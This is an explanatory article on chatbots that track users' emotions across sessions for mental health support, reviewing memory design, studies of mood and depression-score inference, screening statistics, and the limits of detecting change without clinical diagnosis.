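# Chatbots that track emotions over time for mental health support: what they can and cannot safely do without diagnosis

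## What emotion-tracking chatbots are and where diagnosis begins

An emotion-tracking chatbot records how a person feels and uses that record in later conversations. The record can include the person's own ratings, things they mentioned in passing, and the chatbot's estimates of their mood. Longitudinal affective tracking means recording a person's emotional state repeatedly and comparing the entries over days, weeks or months. Cross-session memory is the information a chatbot keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones.

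Emotion-tracking chatbots predate the current technology. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) places Woebot among the forerunners of today's systems. Woebot combined mood tracking with short daily dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, added open-ended conversation, so users can now leave a record of their mood without filling in a mood diary.

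Few of these products claim to diagnose anything. But a long record of someone's feelings is much like the material clinicians use to make diagnoses, and it is not obvious when using that record becomes diagnosis.

### One user over three weeks

Ruth, an invented user, writes to a chatbot most evenings. In the first week, she sleeps badly for four nights before a deadline and writes that she is worn out. In the second, she quarrels with her brother, cancels a dinner and writes that she can't be bothered with people. The third week goes better. She sleeps, makes up with her brother and goes swimming. That Sunday, she writes "tired again today".

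A chatbot without memory has only those three words to go on. It might reply kindly and sensibly, but it would give much the same reply to someone who had not slept properly in a month.

A chatbot with memory also has notes on the bad nights, the quarrel and the recovery, so it can ask whether this feels like the week of the deadline. *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity* (Jewell, 2026), a paper with an author at the wellness company Yuna Health, gives an argument and a period of poor sleep as examples of events such a system should store in order, with dates. But Jewell points out that a system can store the fact that a user often discusses work stress without recording whether that stress has grown over the past month. The chatbot also has no record of the evenings when Ruth did not write, which may have been her worst or her best.

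A clinician may have met Ruth once in those three weeks, so the chatbot has more information about her. But the clinician would ask about what Ruth did not volunteer, including whether this has happened before, how she is coping at work, what she drinks, which medicines she takes, whether a physical illness could explain the tiredness, and whether she has thought about suicide. The clinician would also consider how she looks and sounds. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) lists body language, facial expression and the tone and rhythm of the voice among the cues that professionals use and that chatbots working mainly from text can miss. The clinician uses these answers and observations to form a working explanation of what is wrong and what keeps it going, and revises it at each meeting. Clinical judgement, in this sense,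 is a qualified person's decision about what symptoms mean, how serious they are and what care should follow. In Ruth's case, the clinician might well decide that a deadline and a family row explain her symptoms and that she needs no care.

### Four kinds of chatbot

Ruth could have had these conversations on four kinds of product, which differ in their intended purpose and in whether anyone else monitors the chats.

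General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are built for finding information, writing and completing tasks, but people also talk to them about their feelings. Wellness chatbots are designed to address stress or emotional wellbeing but make no medical claims. One current example is Yuna, which Jewell describes as developed with clinical input. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* defines companion AI as AI that developers build to act like a person with whom the user can form a relationship. Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, is among the best-known companion apps. For emotional tracking, it makes sense to separate companions from general assistants, because a company that sells a relationship has its own reasons to make its product remember users. The American Psychological Association's advisory puts the two in the same class.

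The fourth kind of tool is supervised by clinicians. Sage, from the New York company Jimini Health, offers patients support and reminders before, after and between therapy sessions. MedCity News (2026) reports that a human clinical team supervises every interaction and that clinicians make all care decisions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that clinicians have full access to each patient's exchanges with the system. Both outlets were covering a funding round, and Jimini Health (2026) likewise promises clinicians' "oversight of every patient interaction". Oversight could mean reading messages as they arrive or reviewing a log the next morning, which may come too late for a patient in trouble at night. In another arrangement, studied by Habicht (2025), patients in England's NHS Talking Therapies service used a therapy support tool from the company Limbic alongside human-led group therapy.

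Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. The share is 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which breaks down the same survey by age. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 have turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of these users had told nobody. All these figures count anyone who uses chatbots this way at all, so they don't separate one-time use from regular use.

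### How memory passes from one conversation to the next

A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so other software has to store memories for it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models misuse stored memories, describes the usual arrangement as four steps: extract, store, retrieve or insert, and respond.

Extraction means picking out statements worth keeping. The software might take "slept badly before a work deadline" from Ruth's first week. Products differ in when they do this. Anthropic's assistant Claude saves topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT at first relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes ChatGPT's newer method, a background process that works across many chats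 and keeps rewriting the whole memory.

The system then stores the results, typically as short pieces of text. Pulipaka and colleagues write the store for a user *u* as a set of statements, M_u = {m₁, …, m_n}. Company policy partly determines what is stored. Claude does not save topics such as health by default, though users can turn this on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. The same three weeks could therefore leave a much fuller emotional record in one product than in another. What Ruth said about her feelings and what the system inferred about them are both affective data.

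When Ruth starts a new conversation and types a message *q*, the system puts stored text in front of it. In the simplest design it inserts everything, so that the model receives the prompt

p = [M_u ‖ q],

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The alternative is to search the store and insert only what seems relevant. ChatGPT looks for past context when that is likely to improve the response, and Claude can search old conversations on request.

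Finally, the model *f* draws its reply *y* from a range of possible replies to the prompt *p*, which Pulipaka and colleagues write as y ~ f(· | p). Ruth's history affects the reply only as text in that prompt, much as if she had pasted in a page of notes herself, so the wording of the notes matters. "Ruth has trouble sleeping" and "Ruth slept badly for four nights in early March" come from the same evenings, but the first turns a bad week into a trait. OpenAI illustrates keeping memory current with a trip to Singapore, which the system moves into the past tense once the trip is over. Feelings are harder to update this way because they rarely have a set end date.

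### Emotion, mood and disorder

Ruth's anger at her brother is an emotion, a reaction to something specific that passes within minutes or hours. The flatness of her second week is a mood, which lasts longer and need not be about anything. A disorder is a clinical category that requires more than a low mood. For major depression, the standard American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with the person's life, and the clinician must rule out other explanations, such as a drug or another medical condition. Judging by her messages, Ruth had only two or three symptoms, and had them only briefly.

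Researchers often rate feelings on two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). Panic and exhaustion both have low valence, but panic has much higher arousal. On a single good-to-bad scale, Ruth's fury on Tuesday and her listlessness on Friday would get the same score.

The numbers can also come from two sources. Self-report is the person's own rating or description, such as when Ruth enters 4 out of 10. Inferred mood is the system's estimate from her words or behaviour, such as when software labels "fine, whatever" as irritation. Self-report has errors too, because people misremember and round up, but the person can at least vouch for what they reported. Jewell recommends that systems give structured self-report more weight than inference from conversation when deciding whether a recurring pattern is real.

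The PHQ-9, the nine-question version of the Patient Health Questionnaire, is the most common structured self-report in this field. It asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had problems such as low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. The usual cut-off is 10, the score at which the moderate range begins and services commonly investigate further. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about thoughts of death or self-harm and runs from 0 to 24. Researchers often choose it when nobody would be available to follow up a worrying answer.

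A score of 10 is not a diagnosis. A parent with a newborn could reach that cut-off with no low mood or loss of interest, by scoring 3 for sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for appetite and 2 for concentration. Without at least one of those two missing symptoms, the parent could not meet the manual's definition of depression.

Some people above any cut-off will not have the condition, then, and some below it will. Four measures describe how well a questionnaire or a mood-inferring system sorts people, judged against a reference such as a clinician's interview:

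- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the condition.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so that 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

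Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 people take it in a clinic where 300 of them are depressed. It correctly flags 240 of the 300 and wrongly flags 70 of the other 700, so 77% of its flags are right. If 1,000 users of a general chatbot take the same test and 50 of them are depressed, it flags 40 people correctly and 95 wrongly, so 30% of its flags are right. The AUC could be identical in both places, so a user can't judge from a high AUC alone whether to believe an alert.

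### From recording to treatment

The invented messages below show what a system might do with Ruth's history, ordered roughly from the smallest claim about her to the largest.

| Step | What Ruth might read | What it claims about her |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | "Tuesday: mood 4 out of 10, five hours' sleep." | She reported this on that day. |
| Awareness feedback | "Your lowest ratings came after your shortest nights." | Her record contains this pattern. |
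| Screening | "Your PHQ-9 score is 12. It would be worth seeing someone for a full assessment." | She is more likely than most people to have a condition that needs checking. |
| Monitoring | "Your score has gone from 14 to 7 since April." | Her symptoms have really changed. |
| Diagnosis | "You have major depressive disorder." | A named disorder accounts for her symptoms, and other explanations do not. |
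| Treatment | "Start weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy." | This intervention suits her and should do more good than harm. |

The term "monitoring" doesn't quite fit these chatbots. In a clinic, monitoring usually accompanies treatment and implies that someone will act if the score worsens. A chatbot can plot the same scores for a person whom no clinician has ever assessed, with nobody there to respond to them.

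Diagnosis in the strict sense begins at the fifth step, with a judgement about what the symptoms mean, and Jewell is explicit that even a well-designed memory cannot replace that judgement. But the tool's statements change earlier, at screening, when they start to be about Ruth's health rather than her record. She can check statements about the record against her own entries, but not statements about her health. Awareness feedback, the step before screening, is therefore the last one at which she can dispute what the tool tells her, which is much of its appeal when no clinician is involved.

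Makers and regulators tend to classify chatbots by what their makers claim they can do. Wright (2025), in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, a presentation to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration, separated chatbots whose makers claim to "diagnose, treat or cure" a disorder from wellness and general chatbots whose makers do not. This is a workable basis for legal categories, but a chatbot's replies may not match its marketing. A general assistant whose maker claims nothing medical can still tell a user "that sounds like depression", which is very close to a diagnosis. Users may also reach that conclusion on their own, perhaps from nothing more than a chart of bad weeks. Purohit and Heuer, who interviewed 20 people in the UK living with mental health conditions, consider it possible that users "self-screen" informally with general chatbots.

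Even the bottom step is modest only when Ruth rates her own mood. "Tuesday: mood 4 out of 10" then repeats what she said. If the software inferred the 4 from her phrasing, the entry looks the same on the screen, but it is a claim about her state of mind that she never made.

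## Estimating a user's mood from conversation

To put a number on Ruth's Tuesday, a chatbot can either ask her for one or estimate it from what she wrote.

Asking Ruth how she feels is more trustworthy on any single day, because her feelings are what is being measured, but people stop answering. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites eight digital health studies, with more than 100,000 participants in total, in which the typical participant stayed for only 5.5 days. It also cites research on a mental health app where people whose depression did not improve stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than people who got better. The remaining answers then make the group look healthier than it is. Estimating mood from conversation needs no questionnaire and works for as long as the person keeps writing.

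Software that estimates mood from conversation measures the user's wording, which can change without a change in mood. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-day trial of mindfulness practice with 45 university students. Some used web pages, some a general chatbot and some a chatbot with structured coaching. The students picked an emoji for their mood before and after each session. For the two chatbot groups, software also scored how positive the wording of their first and last messages was. Both measures ran from 0 to 10. The wording became more positive by an average of 4.28 points with the coaching chatbot and 1.59 with the general chatbot, a statistically significant difference. The students' own ratings rose by only 0.61 and 0.14, respectively, and that difference was not significant.

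The trial ended with only 27 students in the two chatbot groups and used a coarse scale of five emojis, so it can't rule out a real difference in mood. Still, 4.28 against 0.61 is a large gap for the same sessions. The software's scores agreed well with those of two human readers, so the wording really had become more cheerful, perhaps because people open a session by describing a problem and close it by saying thank you.

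### The PAIR field study

A fair test of inferred mood compares it with the person's own rating of the same moment, made before they see any estimate. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with PAIR, a support chatbot the team built for the purpose. They recruited 24 adults in the United States. The 19 who finished were 18 to 33 years old, and none was receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment. Over 14 days they completed 1,093 sessions, about 58 each, in the morning, in the evening and whenever something happened they wanted to record.

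In each session, participants described an event, usually by typing, and rated their feelings on three nine-point scales: valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control they felt). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same ratings from the description, but participants submitted their own first and never saw the model's. They then had a guided conversation of about ten turns, typically lasting under three minutes, and rated themselves again.

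The model had more guidance and information than a general assistant would usually have when estimating Ruth's mood. Its instructions followed appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event against their goals. Before estimating the feeling, the model had to infer what the event meant to the participant, what they had wanted and expected, how the event differed from that, and how well they could cope. It also received a profile from an introductory interview, one past event that the participant had rated, and a memory note listing, among other things, where earlier estimates had been wrong.

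| Estimate made before the guided conversation | Correlation with self-report | Average error, in points on the 1–9 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | .669 | 1.20 |
| Dominance | .538 | 1.30 |
| Arousal | .236 | 1.65 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell in perfect step with the ratings, and 0 that they had no linear relation. Squaring the figures gives a rough sense of what they are worth: the valence estimates account for about 45% of the variation in people's ratings, and the arousal estimates for about 6%. (Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, a shorter paper on the same deployment, give .681 for valence, which changes nothing of substance.)

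So the system could usually tell good moods from bad ones but could barely detect how worked up the person was. Classifying arousal only as high or low barely helped. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the result was .154 for arousal and .539 for valence. After the guided conversation, the system also underestimated arousal by 1.1 points on average. Even with a separate scale for arousal, Ruth's record could look much the same whether she was furious or listless.

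In interviews, eight of the 19 participants described cases where PAIR recognised the kind of feeling but misjudged its strength. One said it took her emotions as "way too extreme", and another had only been venting. One likely cause is that PAIR turned speech into text before estimating mood, so it lost the tone of voice. Some participants adapted their wording. One softened it so that the system would not overreact, and another learned to spell out how strongly she felt. This makes a long record harder to interpret, since a later entry may read as calmer only because the writer has learned how the software reacts.

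Other evidence suggests that text can be a better guide to arousal than this. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to predict self-rated feelings from short essays and lists of feeling words by US service workers. The entry's correlation for valence was .667, almost exactly PAIR's, but for arousal it was .554. The task was easier in some respects, because the writers were answering the question "How are you feeling?" and the arousal scale had only three levels. The good arousal result came largely from people whose earlier texts and ratings the model had as examples, so a few honest self-ratings may make later guesses about the same person much better. In a second task, predicting how someone's rating would change at the next entry, the team's best models used only earlier ratings and no text.

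Quan and colleagues also ran two simpler estimators on the same descriptions for comparison. A word list that assigns each word a fixed valence reached a correlation of .318. Claude Opus 4.8 without the appraisal steps reached .640, so most of the gain over the word list came from using a model that reads words in context, and the psychological theory added a little. The error in valence did not reliably decline over the two weeks, so the memory note made no clear difference.

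### Feeling understood, and being corrected

Participants felt understood by PAIR, with ratings averaging 5.45 out of 7 and 96% at 5 or higher. But these ratings had almost no correlation with the size of the error in PAIR's estimates (−.014 for valence, .029 for arousal and .101 for dominance). If people had felt more understood when the estimates were more accurate, the correlations would have been clearly negative. Because nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale, the test could have missed a modest link. However, the interviews also suggest that feeling understood depended little on accuracy, since people mostly felt understood when the chatbot asked follow-up questions and acknowledged the feeling before giving advice.

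Users can feel understood by a chatbot even when it estimates their mood wrongly. This makes supportive conversations easier to design but mood trackers harder to check. A company can't cite satisfied users as evidence that its estimates are right, and a user who feels understood has no particular reason to trust the mood chart.

Corrections are a more direct check, but they were rare. PAIR prompted participants for one whenever they rated its understanding at 4 or below, which produced 44 corrections, in 4% of sessions. In seven of these, the participant said they couldn't judge. Of the other 37, 15 concerned the emotion itself (its direction, strength or tone), eight the situation, eight the system's memory, and six the kind of help the person wanted. The 4% doesn't measure how often the estimates were wrong, because participants never saw the numbers and so couldn't correct them. Valence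 fell by an average of 0.27 points in sessions with a correction and rose by 0.56 in the others. Misunderstandings may have made those conversations worse, or people whose mood was already falling may have been more likely to object.

More worryingly, nine participants said that their corrections did not last or that they eventually stopped making them, while six said that the system took their feedback on board. One participant got a suitable reply to a clarification but later found that the system had forgotten it. Another had to repeat a correction two or three times. A third said that the system still treated an event from three days earlier as current after she had corrected it. The design probably contributed. Each evening a smaller model compressed recurring themes, missed estimates, corrections, the results of earlier advice and the previous four days of context into a note of at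 most 150 words, so a correction could easily be left out.

Losing a user's correction does more damage to a mood record than an ordinary error. Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot that she was joking when she wrote that work was killing her. If the correction isn't saved, the chatbot can make the same mistake next week, and once Ruth tires of objecting, her silence looks like agreement. Quan and colleagues propose asking users to briefly confirm an interpretation before it shapes the guidance. A mood tracker could similarly show Ruth its estimate and store her answer in its place.

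The study doesn't show whether its results would hold for people with depression. Its participants were young, mostly familiar with AI, not in treatment and paid up to $80 for taking part.

### Two attempts to estimate depression scores

Estimating a PHQ-9 score differs from estimating a mood because the questionnaire covers some symptoms that may never come up in conversation. Two 2026 studies of PHQ-9 estimation had very different results.

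Tieleman and colleagues work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, and all of them hold equity in the company. They used data from 3,953 people who filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation with Ash and exchanged at least ten messages with it in the first week. They replaced the part of an openly available language model, Qwen 3.5 27B, that generates text with one that predicts a PHQ-9 score, then trained the model on the conversations of 3,111 of these users. Low scores were scarce, so they added 2,413 people who had not completed the questionnaire, using scores that other models had estimated from their conversations.

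For 422 users who were not in the training data, the model's predictions were off by 3.98 points on average and had a correlation of 0.67 with the real scores. The model distinguished people at or above the cut-off of 10 from people below it with an AUC of 0.88.

For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), Sehgal, Folk and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania recruited 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Participants donated 187,093 ordinary ChatGPT conversations and completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, on which 195 of them scored at or above the cut-off of 10. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.591, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. It caught 49% of the people at or above the cut-off, and only 34% of its flags were correct. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that this is too weak for screening.

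### Why the results differ

The two groups came to their chatbots for different reasons. Ash's users were looking for help. Their average PHQ-9 score was 16, and 82% were at or above the cut-off, compared with 25% of the ChatGPT users. A higher share of depressed people does not in itself raise the AUC, but people who want help with their mood tend to write about it. Much of what depressed people type into a general assistant is about work, errands and homework. In the ChatGPT histories, only 6,639 conversations, or 3.5%, were about mental health, and the average share was 5.7% even among people above the cut-off.

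The timing also differed, as Ash's users filled in the questionnaire just before the week of conversation that the model read, whereas the ChatGPT histories contained a median of 13 active months. The PHQ-8 asks about only two weeks, so a bad fortnight could be obscured by a year of better ones. This may matter less than it seems, because the differences between the two groups did not become sharper when Sehgal and colleagues repeated their comparisons using only the last 14 days before the survey. However, that comparison is noisy, with a median of seven conversations per person, and they did not rerun the classifier on those 14 days.

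The methods also differed. The best ChatGPT classifier counted how often people used certain categories of word and combined the counts in a simple statistical model. The counts carry some information, since people above the cut-off used about 31 first-person singular pronouns per thousand words, compared with about 25 for the others. But they barely distinguish "I'm anxious" from "I'm not anxious any more". Ash's model processed whole conversations in order. PAIR gives some idea of how much this helps, since replacing the word list with a language model doubled the correlation on identical text.

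No study has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. There is evidence against relying too heavily on content, the seemingly obvious explanation. Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026), in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, had people talk for about a minute on subjects such as a favourite holiday, sport or actor. A small language model trained on the transcripts reached an AUC of 0.747 for depression without needing people to talk about symptoms. It was trained on data from over 23,000 people, compared with 766 in the Pennsylvania study. The 0.591 is therefore best taken as the result of counting words in a fairly small sample. A stronger model with more data might well extract more from the same histories, which may worry the people who wrote them.

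The Ash result may slightly overstate how well the method works. Answering nine questions about symptoms could have prompted people to discuss those symptoms in their first conversation. The model also analyzed Ash's replies, not just the users' messages. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies alone contained some information about the user's depression score. Tieleman and colleagues themselves cite earlier research showing that many models tested on a standard set of clinical interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions. If some of the Ash model's accuracy comes from how Ash replies, that part would not carry over to another chatbot.

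### The pull toward the average

The model was off by about four points on average, but its accuracy varied with severity. Tieleman and colleagues sorted the 422 test users into the five standard severity bands and measured recall, the share of people in each band whom the model placed correctly.

| Actual PHQ-9 band | Users | Recall | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 0.03 | 6.43 |
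| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 0.57 | 3.13 |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 0.50 | 3.37 |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 0.45 | 3.12 |
| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 0.40 | 5.04 |

The model classified only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms correctly. It rated 18 as mild and ten as moderate or above, so about a third of this group would have been flagged. It correctly classified 51 of the 127 people with severe symptoms. It rated most of the rest one band too low, but rated 20 as moderate or mild.

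Statistical training tends to produce this pattern when the evidence is weak. A model penalized for errors does best, when unsure, by guessing near the average of the people it learned from. If a conversation contained no information, the safest guess for an Ash user would be around 16. Each clue moves the estimate away from 16, but seldom far enough. The model therefore scores people too high when they are doing well but mention it only in passing, and too low when they are in serious trouble but write briefly. Extra training examples reduced the problem but did not remove it. The same pull toward the average makes it harder to detect change in one person, which the next section covers.

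Some of the error may lie in the questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare 750 training users' PHQ-9 answers with what they wrote. It judged that the conversation contradicted the score in 10.1% of cases overall, but in 33.3% of those in the minimal-severity band. A quarter of the users in that band had answered zero to every question. Some may have been well, while others may have rushed through the form to get to the chatbot.

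If the language model used in the audit gives more weight to the transcript than to the questionnaire, it will mark the questionnaire score as wrong when the two disagree. But the score can be correct, because a person can have two decent weeks and then write at length about an awful year. Wrong scores also can't explain all the errors. If a third of the minimal scores in the test were wrong, that would account for about ten of the 28 misclassified people. Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the person's questionnaire answers, which, as the example of the parent with the newborn showed, are not a diagnosis.

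### What a flag is worth

At the cut-off of 10, the Ash model had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.64. If *p* is the share of users who are above the cut-off, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The top of the fraction is the correct flags, and the bottom is all flags. For 1,000 users, the figures come out as follows.

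| Share above the cut-off | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the Ash test | 736 | 72 | 91% |
| 25%, as among the ChatGPT users | 230 | 270 | 46% |
| 10% | 92 | 324 | 22% |

In the last row, nearly four out of five people told they may be depressed are below the cut-off. The 91% is also less impressive than it looks, because when 80% of users are above the cut-off, a program that flagged everyone would be right 80% of the time.

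A clean result, by contrast, is more reliable when fewer people are above the cut-off. When 80% are above it, the model leaves 192 people unflagged and a third of them are above the cut-off, so not being flagged should reassure nobody. When 10% are above it, the model leaves 584 unflagged and only eight of them are above the cut-off.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new population, which they probably would not. If people had not come to talk about their mood, the model would have less text to work from, and its estimates would still be skewed towards the high scores of its training group. The 22% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

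A company could choose a stricter detector. Tieleman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 assessed diary entries from 91 app users with a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.95. If 10% of people were above the cut-off, 58% of flags would be correct, but the detector would miss 38% of those people. Tieleman and colleagues defend their own balance between missed cases and false alarms by arguing that, in screening, a missed case usually does more harm. That is reasonable if someone follows up each flag with a proper assessment, but in a wellness app with no clinician, users get false alarms without that follow-up.

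### Does voice help?

PAIR's weak point was arousal, and people can hear agitation in a voice, so adding audio seems natural. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) reports evidence that arousal in speech matters more than valence for detecting depression, which makes the idea more attractive.

Combining transcripts with sound has improved depression detection only modestly so far. Abramenko and colleagues, the machine learning team at the voice-analysis company Kintsugi, tested their system on more than 5,000 people. They tuned each version so that its sensitivity and specificity were equal. Both measures were 68.3% using only transcripts, 69.7% using only sound, and 71.0% using the two together. Even the combined version was wrong for about three in ten people with depression and three in ten without it.

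To find out how much of the system's performance came from the voice itself, Abramenko and colleagues made synthetic copies of the voices in 590 recordings and had every copy read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and a passage from *1984* gave 0.67. The sound therefore carries some information, but the system had also been using the words, even though it was meant to analyze only the voice. The copies may have lost some features of the originals, so the true contribution of sound could be larger.

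The system also gave separate scores for depression and anxiety, but across the test group the two correlated at .999. The questionnaire scores correlated at .846, which is high but still allows for people who are anxious without being depressed. The software's scores allowed for almost none, which raises doubts about what it detects. Whatever it picks up is closer to general distress, so an app that displayed both scores would be giving users nearly the same information twice.

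### Accuracy across groups and languages

These figures are averages, and a model can do well on average while failing a particular group. In a 2024 study of Facebook posts that Tieleman and colleagues cite, a model trained on posts by White users predicted other White users' depression scores with a correlation of .39. For Black users the correlation was .13, which is almost useless. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) suggests such gaps may come from differences between groups in vocabulary, grammar, turn-taking and interruption. Tieleman and colleagues do not break down Ash's results by race, sex or age, though they say wider use would require it.

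Results for newer language models are less clear. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 Mini classified depression correctly for 86% of people aged 18 to 44, 87% of those aged 45 to 64 and 93% of those aged 65 and over. This may not mean that the model is better at detecting depression in older people. If fewer of them were depressed, it could score well by classifying most of them as healthy. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 86% across all the models, disorders and racial groups in the study, but some tasks were harder than others, so this range is weak evidence of differences between racial groups.

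Language also has an effect, though a smaller one. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o correctly identified depression severity 44.6% of the time in English and 43.3% in Chinese. Qwen3, a Chinese model, also did worse in Chinese, at 41.7% against 44.7% in English. Both models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it in both languages, but underestimates were more common in Chinese than in English, at 21.7% against 18.5% for GPT-4o and 15.4% against 12.4% for Qwen3. A company that sets an alert threshold using English conversations could therefore miss somewhat more of its Chinese-speaking users.

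## Telling a real change in mood from noise

A model can be good at telling which of two people is more depressed but poor at telling whether either of them is getting better. People differ from one another much more than most of them change from month to month, so a model can look accurate just by learning roughly how depressed each person usually is.

*LONGCOUNSEL-8* (Li, He and Wu, 2026) presents a benchmark for tracking depression over several counselling sessions. In its main dataset, differences between clients made up 77% of the variation in PHQ-8 scores, and a client's score moved by only 2.48 points on average from one session to the next. A hypothetical program that was given each client's average score and repeated it every session would be off by 1.70 points, a smaller error than that of any real method tested, even though it would never report a change.

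In the Ash results, the model made one estimate per user, so its correlation of 0.67 describes how well it ranks different users. Tieleman and colleagues write that the model could also support tracking change within a user, but that it needs validation against such change before anyone relies on it for alerts.

### How far a score has to move

An estimated change is the difference between two estimates, so it contains the errors of both. A reliable change is a difference too large to be plausibly explained by measurement error. The usual test, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published in 1991, divides the difference by the spread that error alone would produce:

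RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff, where S_diff = σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in a single measurement, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on the two occasions. If RC is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the change passes a 95% test, meaning only 5% of people who had not changed would show a difference that large.

Ash's model had a mean absolute error of 3.98 points. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the standard deviation is about 5 points.

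| Errors on the two occasions | S_diff | Change needed to pass the 95% test | Unchanged people who would appear to move by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.1 | about 14 points | 48% |
| Correlated at 0.7 | 3.9 | about 7.6 points | 20% |

The last column uses 5 points because clinicians and researchers commonly treat that as the smallest meaningful change on the PHQ-9. A 5-point improvement may matter a great deal to the person who has it, but the model can't show that it happened because, as Tieleman and colleagues acknowledge, the model's average error is close to 5 points.

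The errors are probably somewhat correlated. If Ruth always writes tersely and the model always scores her two points too low, the two errors cancel when the system subtracts one estimate from the other. But 0.7 is only an illustration, because the Ash study has one estimate per user and can't be used to calculate the real figure.

The calculation also assumes that errors are unbiased and equally large at every level of severity. Neither is true of this model, which pulls its scores toward the average. If a well-calibrated model's estimates correlate at 0.67 with the real scores, they differ by an average of only 0.67², or about 0.45, points for each point of real difference. If that also held within one person, a real fall of 10 points would appear as a fall of about 4.5, which is too small to pass either test in the table. So even with correlated errors, the method may not detect a real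 change.

Self-reported scores also need a margin for error. In the original version of the test, σ is the standard deviation of scores multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the questionnaire's reliability. Scores among Ash's users had a standard deviation of 6.37, so with an assumed reliability of 0.85, a person's self-reported PHQ-9 total would have to change by almost 7 points to pass the test. Averaging four questionnaires before and four after would halve this margin, provided their errors were independent. Averaging repeated model estimates would also reduce their random error, but not their bias.

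### Tracking simulated clients

To test whether software can follow change, researchers need conversations with the same person over time and a depression score for each one. Such records are scarce and hard to share, so Li and colleagues used language models to simulate both counsellor and client in 7,749 series of five sessions. They based the clients' backgrounds on real counselling cases. Each client had a preset score for every session on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, and expressed it through behavioural cues. The sequences of scores came from a year-long study of other real people.

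Li and colleagues ran five existing methods, in nine versions, on the main dataset. The best version's estimates of the change between sessions were off by 2.71 points on average, compared with 2.48 for a program that always predicted no change.

Predicting "no change" is hard to beat when most scores barely move, but it would be useless to anyone hoping to catch a relapse. When the score had moved by five points or more, the methods that read only the current session got the direction right 72% to 84% of the time. This figure overstates how well they would work in practice, because it leaves out all the sessions where little happened. A deployed system would have to make predictions for those sessions too, without any indication of which ones they were.

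When a client crossed the cut-off of 10, the methods detected it at most 33% of the time in the main dataset and 40% in a second one. Two-thirds of the sessions on either side of a crossing were within three points of the cut-off, about the size of the error in a single estimate.

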